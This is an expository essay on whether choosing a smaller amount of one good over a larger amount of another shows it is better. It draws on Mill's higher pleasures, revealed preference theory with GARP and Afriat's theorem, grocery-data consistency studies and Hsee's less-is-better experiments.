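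An 1865 letter shows how hard it is to settle the question from Mill's own words. Writing from Avignon while he was standing for parliament, he says it is "infinitely pleasanter" to read Plato under the mulberry trees than to listen to speeches in the House of Commons. Beaumont remarks that those who hold the lexical view have so little evidence that they can't easily dismiss this as exaggeration. But if they take it literally, Mill thought a month of Plato was worth more than any number of lifetimes of parliament's pleasures.

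Saunders has the most believable view of how people value pleasures, but this is only modest evidence that Mill held it. The inference from the small glass doesn't depend on Mill's view. If Riley is right about Mill, then Mill was describing a much rarer relation than the one between the two wines, and the wine drinker's choice reveals a different quality from "higher quality" in Mill's sense.

### Strong and weak superiority

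*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) distinguishes two senses in which one good can be "better than any amount" of another, for goods of which more is always better. A is *strongly superior* to B, or lexically superior, if any amount of A is better than any amount of B. A is *weakly superior* to B if some amount of A is better than any amount of B.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote an example from James Griffin, who thought that fifty years at a very high level of well-being might outrank any number of years of a life barely worth living. He didn't need to claim the same for five minutes at that high level. They contrast this with a choice between holidays. Someone may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would presumably change their mind, in which case neither kind of superiority holds.

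Cato makes the same distinction about populations. We might think that enough people with wonderful lives are better than any number of people with lives barely worth living, without thinking that a single person with a wonderful life is.

Weak superiority can arise from ordinary values. Suppose each unit of A is worth 6 to a chooser, and b units of B are worth 5b/(b + 1). Each extra unit of B adds value, but less than the one before.

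| Units of B | Value of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4.5 |
| 99 | 4.95 |
| 999,999 | just under 5 |

The value of B never reaches 5, so one unit of A is better than any amount of B. But half a unit of A is worth 3 and two units of B are worth 3.33, so this chooser would take the two units of B. A is therefore weakly but not strongly superior to B. Five-sixths of a unit of A is worth exactly 5, so no amount of B can match that much A or more. For any smaller amount of A, some amount of B is better, though it may have to be large. More than 24 units of B are needed to beat 0.8 of a unit of A.

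This person chooses one unit of A over a million units of B mainly because the value of B levels off as the amount grows. One unit of A is worth 6, and B is worth almost 5 per unit in very small amounts, so A is only about a fifth better. An observer who saw only the choice might wrongly conclude that A had infinite value, or at least that it was a vastly better good.

This is a problem for the last step in part C, where Mill infers from the refusal that one pleasure is far superior in quality. People get tired of pushpin, so a lifetime of it may be worth little more than a good month. A judge might then choose a pleasure that is only somewhat better over a lifetime of pushpin, provided there is enough of that pleasure. To rule this out, an observer has to offer smaller and smaller amounts of the higher pleasure as well as larger and larger amounts of the lower one.

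### Does the value of pleasure add up?

Riley has argued that a hedonist has only two options: either one unit of higher pleasure is worth some finite number of units of lower pleasure, such as ten, in which case quality is just more quantity, or the higher pleasure is infinitely superior. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this assumes value is additive, meaning that the value of several units is the sum of what each would be worth alone. Without that assumption, a higher pleasure can have a finite value that no amount of the lower pleasure reaches. In the example, A is worth 6, and no number of units of B is worth 6.

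Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, calls Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's analysis "fatally flawed" when applied to hedonism. He argues that if pleasure is the only good, each unit of pleasure contributes as much value as any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this claim is ambiguous. In a life with ten equal units of pleasure, each may account for a tenth of the value, but adding an eleventh unit could still increase the value by less than adding a sixth unit to five did.

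Their answer is logically right, but a hedonist would still have to explain why a later unit of pleasure should add less value than an earlier one that is just as pleasant. Boredom easily explains why later hours of pushpin add less value, since a bored player gets less pleasure from each hour, but the same explanation is harder to apply to units of pleasure, because a bored player's hour already contains fewer of them. Observers nearly always have to count hours or glasses, so they should expect the added value to level off whichever side is right about pleasure itself.

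Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss a weaker assumption than additivity, called *independence*, that would also rule out the example. Under independence, if one thing is at least as good as another, replacing the second with the first never makes a larger collection worse. Suppose the chooser has one unit of A, divided into two halves, and that the values of A and B can be added together. A half is worth 3, and so are 1.5 units of B, so the chooser can swap one half for 1.5 units of B and lose nothing. But swapping the other half as well makes the collection worse, because the chooser already has some B, and three units of B are worth only 3.75.

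If independence held, the second swap would be as harmless as the first, so doubling any amount of B that matched half a unit of A would match a whole unit. So if no amount of B can match a whole unit of A, no amount can match half a unit, or even a hundredth of one. Karsten Klint Jensen has proved that weak superiority always amounts to strong superiority when independence holds.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a result about any series of goods in which each is slightly worse than the one before. If the first good is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one, so that enough of it is better than any amount of a good that is only slightly worse. The proof requires only that the chooser can compare every pair of options and that the comparisons are transitive.

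They illustrate this with three items worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further copy of an item adds half as much value as the copy before. The total value of any number of copies therefore stays below 10, 6 and 4 respectively. One copy of the best item is better than any number of copies of the worst, but it isn't better than three copies of the middle item, which are worth 5.25. Two copies of the best item are worth 7.5, which is more than any number of copies of the middle one.

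If poetry is superior to pushpin, and we can get from one to the other through chess, draughts and many smaller steps, then enough of some pleasure along the way is better than any amount of its close neighbour. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest we could either take this as a reason to doubt that poetry is superior to pushpin, or accept that such weak superiority can hold between goods that hardly differ. In their earlier article, they say they can't agree on which response is better.

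### What a finite number of refusals can show

Suppose an observer has seen someone choose one unit of A over ten units of B, then over a thousand, then over a million. If value is proportional to quantity, the exchange rate is at least a million units of B per unit of A. But someone whose rate was two million would have made the same choices, yet would switch if offered three million units of B. The observer can raise the offer again or reduce the amount of A, but a higher finite rate will always fit the choices seen so far, so no finite number of choices can establish lexical superiority.

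A single choice of the lower pleasure over the higher can refute Mill's claim, if it reflects the person's real preference. Mill allowed that such choices might come from weakness or a passing desire. Someone who stops reading after four hours to eat cake may also have reached the point where more reading would add nothing. A better counterexample would be someone who plans to read a little less each week so she can eat out more, and who still thinks on reflection that the trade was good, provided she doesn't just want variety.

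Superiority within one lifetime is easier to test in principle. If there is a largest amount of pushpin a person could enjoy and a smallest amount of poetry that counts as enjoying poetry, one choice could settle it. Given monotonicity and transitivity, someone who prefers the smallest amount of poetry to the largest amount of pushpin must also prefer any larger amount of poetry to any smaller amount of pushpin. But nobody can offer this choice, and a judge who had spent a lifetime on pushpin would have had no time left to experience poetry. When Mill's judges say they would refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure, they are predicting how they would value amounts they have never experienced.

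Evidence can still make lexical superiority more or less plausible. It becomes more plausible if people keep refusing B as each offer grows tenfold and the amount of A shrinks to almost nothing. It also becomes more plausible if the reason they give has nothing to do with amounts. Mill's "sense of dignity" is such a reason, since an activity that someone finds degrading doesn't become less degrading when there is more of it. But Michael Hauskeller, one of the critics Saunders answers, argues that dignity has no place in hedonism. If he is right, people who refuse out of dignity value something besides pleasure.

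A chain of trades through other goods is evidence against lexical superiority. If someone would give up some poetry for enough chess, some chess for enough draughts, and some draughts for enough pushpin, an observer has reason to doubt that she would refuse every amount of pushpin offered for some of her poetry. This isn't proof, because the value of pushpin may level off before there is enough to make up for the lost poetry.

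The risks people take are also relevant. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that if one prize is lexically better than another, even a small chance of the better prize may be worth more than the certainty of the other. A reader who crosses a busy road to buy chocolate accepts a tiny chance of being killed and losing all the poetry she would have read. If poetry were lexically superior to chocolate for her, and she had no other reason to go out, she should stay at home. But few people think about such a small risk, so her choice would be better evidence against this superiority if she had considered the risk and decided that the chocolate was worth it.

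## Inferring preferences from purchases under a budget

Mill had to rely on what his judges said they would refuse, because nobody could offer them the choice he had in mind. Shoppers make real choices every day, and an observer can use prices to work out what they gave up.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases alone. Economists had explained purchases by the "utility", or satisfaction, that goods give people, which nobody could observe. Samuelson thought this explanation had become circular, and suggested comparing the costs of bundles of goods instead. If someone buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the first. Stanley Wong, who wrote a book on the theory, quotes Samuelson as saying that this starting point gave "all the elements of the previous analysis".

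Suppose A costs 2 per unit, B costs 1, and a buyer has 10 to spend. They could buy 5 A, 10 B, or a mixture such as 3 A and 4 B. They buy 5 A. Since 10 B would have cost the same, 5 A is *revealed preferred* to 10 B. If more of a good is better than less (monotonicity), 10 B is better than 5 B, so 5 A is better than 5 B.

As in the wine example, the buyer chooses a smaller amount over a larger one, but here the observer infers the larger amount from prices instead of seeing it offered. At these prices, one unit of A costs as much as two units of B, so anyone with the receipt and a price list can work out how much B the buyer could have bought instead. The observer doesn't need to know the buyer's income, because the buyer could have afforded any bundle that cost no more than what they spent.

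If the buyer had taken 10 B instead, the observer couldn't have told which good the buyer thinks is better, as with the larger glass of wine.

### Purchases that contradict each other

Now suppose the prices change to 1 for A and 2 for B. The same buyer, again with 10 to spend, buys 5 B, although 5 A would have cost only 5. The earlier purchase showed that this buyer prefers 5 A to 5 B, and the new one shows the opposite.

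The *weak axiom of revealed preference* rules this out. The version in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) amounts to saying that if someone buys x when y costs no more, they never buy y when x costs strictly less. The second condition is strict because someone who can afford x with money left over could buy x and something extra. If they buy y anyway, they must like y more than x.

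Contradictions can also run through several purchases. In this example the buyer spends 10 each time:

| Purchase | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 A |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 B |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 C |

The first purchase shows that 5 A is better than 5 B, which would have cost only 5. The second shows that 5 B is better than 5 C, and the third that 5 C is better than 5 A. These three rankings form a cycle, although no two of the purchases violate the weak axiom. When the buyer chose 5 B, for example, 5 A would have cost 20, which was over budget.

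The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) covers chains of purchases of any length. If each bundle in a chain from x to y is revealed preferred to the next, the buyer never takes y when x costs strictly less. With only two goods, GARP is equivalent to the weak axiom, so an observer comparing two wines can check purchases two at a time.

A violation doesn't always mean that the buyer's preferences are inconsistent. Tastes may have changed between purchases, or the buyer may have taken a high price as a sign of quality. Dziewulski and colleagues also give an example with goods sold only in whole units. Suppose a shopper with £3 to spend each time buys one bottle of wine A at £3 when wine B costs £2, and later buys one bottle of B at £3 when A costs £2. This violates GARP, but a shopper who likes the two wines equally and can afford only one bottle each time gets no less wine by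 choosing the more expensive one. If the shopper also wanted something they could buy in any amount, they would choose the cheaper bottle and spend the remaining £1 on that, and the violation would disappear.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved *utility function* fits the list. A utility function gives every bundle a score, and it fits if the buyer never passed over an affordable bundle with a higher score. "Well-behaved" means that more of any good raises the score, that the score never jumps, and that the function is concave, which for a single good means that each extra unit adds no more than the one before.

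Purchases that fit such a function must satisfy GARP. If they formed a circle like the one in the table, the score would never rise around the circle and would fall at least once, so 5 A would score less than itself.

The surprising part is that a function always exists when there is no such circle. Afriat's method gives each purchase t two numbers: a score u for the bundle that the buyer took, and a positive number λ for how much an extra unit of money would have added to the score. Together they put a ceiling on the score of every other bundle x:

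score of x ≤ u + λ × (cost of x − amount spent), at the prices of purchase t.

Each bundle's score is then the lowest of its ceilings. A bundle that cost no more than the buyer spent at purchase t can't score more than u. GARP guarantees that there are numbers for which no purchase sets a ceiling below the score of a bundle the buyer chose on another occasion.

The theorem assumes that the buyer prefers more to less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some assumption of this kind, any list of purchases would fit, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Requiring the utility function to be concave as well rules out no further purchases, because if any utility function on which more is better fits the purchases, a concave one fits too. So purchases under a budget can never show that a buyer values each extra unit of a good more than the last.

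Usually many functions fit the purchases, and they can differ on which good is better. Each row of the next table gives the value a possible buyer puts on *a* units of A together with *b* units of B. If A costs 2, B costs 1 and each buyer has 10 to spend, none of them can do better than buying 5 units of A.

| Value of a units of A and b units of B | 1 A or 1 B? | 5 A or 5 B? | 20 A or 20 B? |
|---|---|---|---|
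| 3a + b | A (3 to 1) | A (15 to 5) | A (60 to 20) |
| the smaller of a + 3b and 4 + 0.2a + 0.1b | B (3 to 1) | A (5 to 4.5) | A (8 to 6) |
| the smaller of 2a + b and 10 + 0.1a + b | A (2 to 1) | A (10 to 5) | B (20 to 12) |

The second buyer would rather have a single B than a single A, but soon has enough of B. The third has little use for more than about five A, but would keep adding B. The purchase proves that all three prefer A to B at any equal amount from 5 to 10 units. An observer who has seen only this purchase can't tell the three buyers apart.

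*Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states that if someone's purchases don't reveal, directly or through a chain, that one of their bundles is at least as good as another, then some preference that fits the purchases ranks the other bundle higher. So passing the test doesn't by itself show whether A or B is better. To show that, the observer has to find a purchase, or a chain of purchases, that leads from a smaller amount of A to a larger amount of B.

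Observing more purchases at different prices narrows down the preferences a buyer could have. *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) uses purchases to put upper and lower bounds on the spending that would leave a consumer equally well off at other prices, and shows that these bounds tighten with more observations. But however many purchases we observe, the scores only give a ranking. The first buyer in the table scores 5 A at 15 and 5 B at 5, and squaring every score would fit the purchase just as well, so we can't conclude that 5 A is three times as good as 5 B.

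### How large is a violation?

Violations of GARP differ in severity, from a shopper who breaks it once by a few pence to one who regularly pays double. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of this severity, which Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, describe as the most commonly used.

*Afriat's efficiency index* ignores small differences in cost by using a fraction e. If e is 0.95, for example, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most 95% of what the buyer spent. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons that could contradict each other. The index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, so a buyer with no violations scores 1.

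The buyer who took 5 A when A cost 2 and B cost 1, and then 5 B when A cost 1 and B cost 2, scores 0.5. Each time they spent 10 when the other bundle cost 5, so the contradiction remains until e falls to 5/10. Someone who made the same mistake when the more expensive good cost only 5% more would score 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Economists often interpret the index as a measure of wasted money. The first buyer could have bought the same two bundles for half the total by buying each good when it was cheaper.

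Crawford and Pless also give another reading, in which the buyer chose perfectly both times but with different preferences. We can't tell from the purchases which reading is right. Crawford and Pless treat violations as waste for the practical reason that we can observe costs but not changes in preference.

The index can also miss a contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that it may equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a comparison depends on two bundles costing exactly the same. In the running example, suppose the buyer takes 5 A when 10 B would have cost the same, and later, when A and B both cost 1, takes 10 B. The first purchase implies that 10 A is better than 10 B, but at equal prices the buyer could have had 10 A and didn't take it. Lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison, since 10 B cost the full 10, and without that comparison there is no contradiction,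 so the index is 1. This matters here because the buyer took B when the amounts were equal, contrary to the inference from the small glass.

The *money pump index* does detect this case. It is based on a hypothetical trader who buys each bundle where it is cheap and sells it to the buyer at the prices the buyer actually paid. The trader could buy the 5 A for 5 at the later prices and sell them for the 10 that the buyer paid at the earlier prices, but would make nothing on the 10 B. The trader's profit is 5 and the buyer's total spending is 20, so the index is 0.25.

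### Baskets that hold both goods

Most shoppers don't spend all their money on one good. Suppose the buyer with 10 to spend, at prices of 2 for A and 1 for B, takes 3 A and 4 B. If a little more A had been worth more to them than twice that amount of B, they would have bought more A and less B, and if it had been worth less, they would have bought less A and more B. So at these amounts, a little more A is worth about the same to them as twice that amount of B.

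In the usual diagram, an *indifference curve* joins all the bundles that a buyer finds equally good. Dziewulski and colleagues note that the curve through the chosen bundle just touches the budget line. The curve's slope at that point is the buyer's exchange rate at the margin, and the budget line's slope is the ratio of the prices.

If two buyers are free to adjust how much they buy, both have a marginal exchange rate of 2, even if one spends nine tenths of the budget on A and the other spends one tenth. This rate equals the ratio of the prices, which the observer already knew. It doesn't show how much either buyer values A as a whole, just as a household's water bill doesn't show what the household would pay to avoid thirst.

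A mixed basket supports one version of the original inference. A buyer who chose 3 A and 4 B could have had 10 B instead. Both options include 4 B, so on top of those four, 3 A is at least as good as 6 more B, and therefore better than 3 more B. The buyer could also have had 5 A, so on top of 3 A, 4 B is at least as good as 2 more A. This second comparison doesn't show which good is better per unit, because the buyer chose the larger number of units.

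Buying some of each good therefore always counts in favour of the dearer one, but only for someone who already has the rest of the basket. Meat and vegetables are a good example because shops sell both by weight. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints sample records in which one shopper at a Chinese supermarket pays 45 yuan for 1.5 kg of meat and 2 yuan a kilogram for vegetables. The money spent on meat would have bought another 22.5 kg of vegetables. The shopper took the much smaller amount, but hardly anyone has a use for that many more vegetables, so the choice is very weak evidence of which food the shopper would rather live without.

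To learn more, an observer has to watch how purchases change with prices. If A becomes more expensive and the buyer keeps buying some of it but cuts back on B, the first few units of A must be worth a lot of B. The price at which the buyer stops buying A is an upper limit on what the first unit is worth to them. An observer can also look for shoppers who buy only one of the two goods, like the buyer who took 5 A, because their choices are direct comparisons of the two goods.

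### Tests on real purchases

Chen and colleagues tested 1,055 of the supermarket's regular customers, using two years of monthly spending on meat and vegetables. Only 15.5% had no violations, but the average efficiency index was 0.946, so cutting budgets by about 5% would remove a typical shopper's violations. Only 6.2% of simulated shoppers who divided each month's budget at random scored above 0.9.

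They also compared each customer with a shuffled version who faced the same prices and budgets but whose monthly splits between meat and vegetables were in random order. Only 22.65% of customers were significantly more consistent than their shuffled versions at the 5% level. By the same test, 77% of these people were approximately consistent in an experiment where they divided tokens between two risky accounts. Chen and colleagues conclude that supermarket choices are more random. Some of the gap may come from steady habits, because someone who splits their money nearly the same way every month will look consistent in any order.

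Some of the apparent inconsistency also comes from real changes in taste. Customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, with a shift towards vegetables. If a household prefers asparagus in April and stew in November, pooling the two months can make its choices look mistaken. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026), a study of households' cereal purchases, lists further causes of violations, including temporary promotions, stocks at home and unmeasured product features.

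*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) finds a similar pattern in American grocery records, where 396 of 494 households violate GARP. Averaging over all of a household's cycles of contradictory purchases had been impractical because the number of possible cycles grows explosively with the number of purchases. With 25 purchases, more than a trillion cycles of length ten are possible. Kader samples cycles instead, correcting for how often each length turns up, and estimates that a trader could extract about 6% of the spending in an average cycle. Most households' purchases are therefore inconsistent, but usually only slightly.

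Crawford and Pless found an average efficiency index of 0.51 in barcode records of daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households in 2015, which they interpret to mean that households wasted about half of their day-to-day spending. Two earlier studies of monthly grocery data had found 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to having about 129 observations per household instead of 24 or 26, since additional purchases can reveal new contradictions but can't remove existing ones.

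The Danish figure is hard to accept as a measure of waste. A household buys only a few products on any one day, so 98% of the prices needed for the comparisons were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from the prices recorded for the same product on other days. The household may not have faced those prices. People also buy coffee one day and tea the next because they have run out of each in turn. Crawford and Pless reply that people who reported more stress and worry had higher scores, which would not happen if the scores were only an artefact of daily data. This is evidence that the scores measure something real about households, but it doesn't show that the average household could live as well on half the money.

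A good score can also mislead. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible ways to spend a person's budgets that satisfy GARP. In one example with two budgets, the share is 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three. In simulations with 24 goods and ten purchases, with prices about as varied as those Denver households paid, it is 0.9996, so someone who filled their basket at random would almost certainly pass.

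The reason is that a violation requires each bundle in a cycle to be affordable when the buyer chose the one before it. For at least one of these bundles, that means spending mostly on goods that were relatively cheap on the other occasion. Random spending over many goods is rarely so lopsided. Sorting the 24 goods into six groups of four, and also requiring consistency within each group, reduces the share that passes to at most 0.07. So an observer comparing two wines learns more from spending on those two wines than from testing the whole shopping basket, provided the buyer treats wine as a separate decision and the prices vary enough.

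The same weakness affects attempts to combine several buyers to learn what informed people in general prefer. Seror (2025), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, studied 480 households from the American panel over 26 months. Pairs of households almost always appeared able to share one set of preferences, with an average probability of 0.99. Seror then repeatedly drew purchases from every household and sorted the households into groups whose combined purchases satisfied GARP. Any two households were in the same group only about 37% of the time. Two shoppers can seem to agree because they never faced prices that would have revealed their differences, and adding a third shopper's purchases may expose a contradiction between them.

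## Other reasons for taking the smaller amount

A shopper who buys one bottle of an expensive wine instead of three bottles of a cheaper one for the same total price may think the expensive wine is better. But the shopper may also have no room for three bottles, or may be buying a present for someone who looks at labels. To rule out such explanations, an observer has to work out where each one interferes with the inference.

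### When more is worse

Someone who has already had two glasses may want only a little more of anything. Someone else may expect a hangover from the larger glass, and a person in a tiny flat may take one case of X over three of Y. Monotonicity fails for Y in all three examples.

One extra choice can check for all of these. The observer offers the same person, in the same circumstances, either 125 ml or 250 ml of Y. If the person takes the larger glass, the observer no longer has to assume monotonicity between those two amounts. If they take the smaller one, their earlier choice of X is only weak evidence about which wine is better. The observer can also remove the causes by pouring small measures for people who haven't been drinking, or by delivering a case one bottle at a time. Letting people sell what they can't store would help too, but then they might take Y for the money.

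This check misses side effects that are too mild to outweigh the extra wine. Suppose Y gives someone a slight headache and X doesn't. They might still prefer 250 ml of Y to 125 ml of Y, but take the small glass of X to avoid the headache. The argument still works, because this person prefers X to Y in equal amounts. An observer buying wine for a party would count the headache against Y's quality, but one judging flavour wouldn't.

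Saunders suggests replacing wine with philosophers' publications partly because of the hangover objection. But his new example has a similar problem, which he mentions in a note. The British government's 2014 assessment of university research considered only four pieces of work per researcher. Under this rule, someone with four three-star papers was worth more than someone with three such papers and any number of two-star ones. A department that hired the first person would have taken the smaller record, perhaps only because papers after the fourth didn't count. To rule this out, an observer would have to ask whom the department would choose if every paper counted.

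### The second-largest slice of cake

The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered two slices, the guest takes the smaller one. If the host adds a third slice bigger than both, the guest takes the slice they turned down before. Economists call this a violation of *contraction consistency*, which requires the choice to stay the same when an option the chooser didn't take is removed.

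If the two slices came from different cakes, an observer might wrongly conclude that the guest thought the smaller slice came from the better cake. Where the argument fails depends on how we describe the options. If they are just amounts of cake, line 1 is false, since the guest took the slice they liked less. If one option is "taking the biggest slice", the guest prefers what they took, but monotonicity fails because taking more would be rude. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. For example, the guest might be delighted if the host served them the biggest slice.

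An observer can test for politeness by adding a larger option. Suppose someone who took 125 ml of X over 250 ml of Y is now also offered 500 ml of Y. If they think X is much better, they will take X again, or perhaps the 500 ml of Y if the extra amount makes up for the difference in quality. Someone with the guest's manners will take the 250 ml of Y.

Adding an option can also change what people believe about the others. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), a diner picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also has frog's legs. Sen explains this by the "epistemic value" of the menu, meaning what the diner can learn from it. A restaurant that serves frog's legs may have a chef who can cook a good steak. Similarly, a drinker who sees a half-litre glass of Y might suspect that the host is trying to get rid of it. It is simpler to let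 people choose in private and tell them that nobody else will get what they leave.

### Status and moral duty

People may also take a small glass in company because small measures seem refined. They might then take 125 ml even when both glasses contain Y, which would violate monotonicity. Offering them the two glasses of Y would reveal this, provided the same people were watching.

It isn't clear whether larger or smaller sizes are more impressive. A 2012 experiment found that people saw larger sizes as a sign of higher status. In *Super-Size Me*, Tunca, Ziano and Xu repeated the experiment with 415 people and found a difference in the opposite direction that was not statistically significant.

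A drinker may choose a smaller glass of X over a larger glass of Y because X has a prestigious label. The argument's premises can all be true in this case, since the drinker prefers X and would also take it if the glasses were equal. But an observer who concludes that X tastes better could be wrong. Hiding the labels and prices would help rule out this explanation.

Moral duty causes the same problem. Someone might take one bar of chocolate from a company that pays its farmers well over two bars from a company that doesn't, even if they taste the same. Mill excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation. Otherwise, someone who reads to a sick neighbour instead of playing cards would seem to show that reading aloud is the higher pleasure.

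To rule out duty, an observer can try to keep the choice from affecting whoever would otherwise benefit from it. In the chocolate case, the observer could buy both kinds beforehand and explain that nobody's pay depends on which one the person takes. Where that is impossible, the observer can ask what the person would choose if they felt no duty, but then has to trust the answer. Some people also think it is wrong to take more than they need. They would take the smaller amount of either good, so offering them a choice between two amounts of Y would identify them.

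### Wanting some of each

Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate?*, argues that Mill treats the ranking of pleasures as an empirical question but that his evidence is inconclusive. One of her objections is that people may want variety. If someone who enjoys both reading and cake refuses to give up reading for any amount of cake, they may just prefer some of each to any amount of either one, so their refusal doesn't show that they think reading is the higher pleasure.

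This could badly mislead an observer. Suppose r hours of reading are worth r/(r + 1) to someone, c slices of cake are worth c/(c + 1), and the two values add up. One hour and one slice are then worth ½ + ½ = 1. Either one alone is always worth less than 1, so this person wouldn't give up the hour of reading for any amount of cake, or the slice of cake for any amount of reading. Neither refusal shows that one pleasure is higher, because this person values both in the same way.

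People may well refuse to trade either good for a larger amount of the other, as Anderson's example of books and dessert suggests. Schaupp thinks this should make us hesitate, though she grants that Mill may have believed people would give up chocolate for a completely pleasurable life of just reading.

All the premises hold in this case. The refusal shows that reading is worth more than extra cake to someone who already has cake. The observer mistakenly treats the refusal as a comparison between reading alone and cake alone.

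Saunders agrees that most of us value variety, but replies that in a fair test the judges should compare some amount of X alone with some amount of Y alone, never both pleasures with a larger amount of Y. In the example, one hour of reading is worth ½ and two slices of cake are worth ⅔, so on a fair test this person would take the cake. Saunders gives a similar reply to Hauskeller, who objects that most people wouldn't give up sex for any amount of opera.

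This reply leaves Mill's comparison of whole ways of life much weaker. An intelligent person who refuses to become a fool may just want to keep both intellectual and bodily pleasures, and Saunders calls Mill's remarks on this comparison "somewhat careless". Mill thought it an "unquestionable fact" that people who know both ways of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. If Saunders is right, this preference doesn't show that intellectual pleasures are better than bodily ones.

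A fair comparison would be between a life of only bodily pleasures and a life of only intellectual ones, with no enjoyment of food, drink or sex. It is much less obvious which life people would choose. Mill's evidence is more useful if, as Beaumont suggests, he was ranking ways of living, because variety may be part of what makes a way of living better.

A desire for variety can affect the choice even when people can pick only one of the two goods. Someone who has eaten cake all week may choose an hour of reading just for a change. An observer can check for this by repeating the offer after a week of reading, and by seeing whether the same person will sometimes take a little cake over a lot of reading.

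Schaupp complains that Schmidt-Petri's wine example is misleading because both bottles give the same type of pleasure. Saunders answers that the example compares the wines themselves, with wine standing in for pleasure. But the similarity also makes variety less of a problem for an observer, because someone who turns down Y still gets to drink wine.

### Hsee's ice cream experiments

So far the chooser has known which amount was larger. Hsee (1998) showed in *Less Is Better* that people can value a smaller amount of a good more highly than a larger amount when they see only one of the two.

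In one experiment, 69 students imagined wanting ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One group read about a vendor who put 8 ounces of Häagen-Dazs in a 10-ounce cup. Another group read about a vendor who put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Each student gave the most they would pay, which averaged $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. A third group saw both servings and offered more for the larger one, $1.85 compared with $1.56.

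Hsee found the same pattern in two more pricing experiments:

| Goods | Students | Larger amount, seen alone | Smaller amount, seen alone | Larger amount, seen together | Smaller amount, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with amounts in ounces | 69 | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings only | 98 | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, 31 or 24 intact pieces | 104 | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

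In the experiment with drawings, the larger serving exactly filled its cup, so a half-empty cup can't explain the result. The larger dinnerware set contained everything in the smaller one, plus seven intact cups and saucers and nine broken ones.

Hsee also asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye present from a friend. Some imagined a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, and others a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the friend's generosity 5.00 on average for the coat and 5.63 for the scarf.

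Hsee's explanation is that people who see only one option rely on whatever is easy to judge. Few of us know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but we can all see when a cup is overflowing. People who see both cups can easily tell which holds more. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls seeing one option *separate evaluation* and seeing both *joint evaluation*.

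The inference from the small glass requires joint evaluation. An observer who compared the prices from the separate groups and concluded that the 7-ounce vendor sold better ice cream would be wrong, because the ice cream was the same in both cups. Nobody in those groups had turned down the larger serving, so line 1 of the argument doesn't apply to them. Hsee similarly points out that they did not knowingly prefer the option with less.

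Inferences from purchases also have this problem, because a shopper may pick up one bottle without noticing how much of another wine the same money would buy.

### Can people be misled by seeing both?

Seeing both options doesn't guarantee a good judgement. In an earlier study by Hsee, when people saw two dictionaries separately, they put a higher value on one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover than on one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When they saw them side by side, they preferred the one with more entries. The Marginal Revolution blog post *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that the side-by-side judgement could be the mistaken one. The bigger dictionary may be worse to use because it is heavier and finding a word takes longer.

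FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2021 study by Anvari and colleagues. People who compared scenarios side by side overestimated how much happier they would be selling 160 copies of a book than selling 80. They did not make this mistake when the scenarios differed in kind rather than amount.

If anything, this bias makes it safer to infer that X is better when someone chooses the small glass of X. If seeing both glasses makes the extra wine seem more important than it is, some people who think X is better will still take the larger glass of Y. Those who take the small glass of X do so despite the bias. The observer will therefore miss some real differences in quality but is less likely to infer one that doesn't exist.

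Which good is better is a separate question from which one people will enjoy more, because people usually consume one thing at a time. Hsee imagines a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends the one that readers, who will each see only one version, would enjoy less.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, 2023) repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. In all three, people who saw only one of the two options again valued the lesser one more highly. The difference was 0.32 standard deviations for the ice cream (0.74 in the original) and 0.76 for the dinnerware (0.97 in the original).

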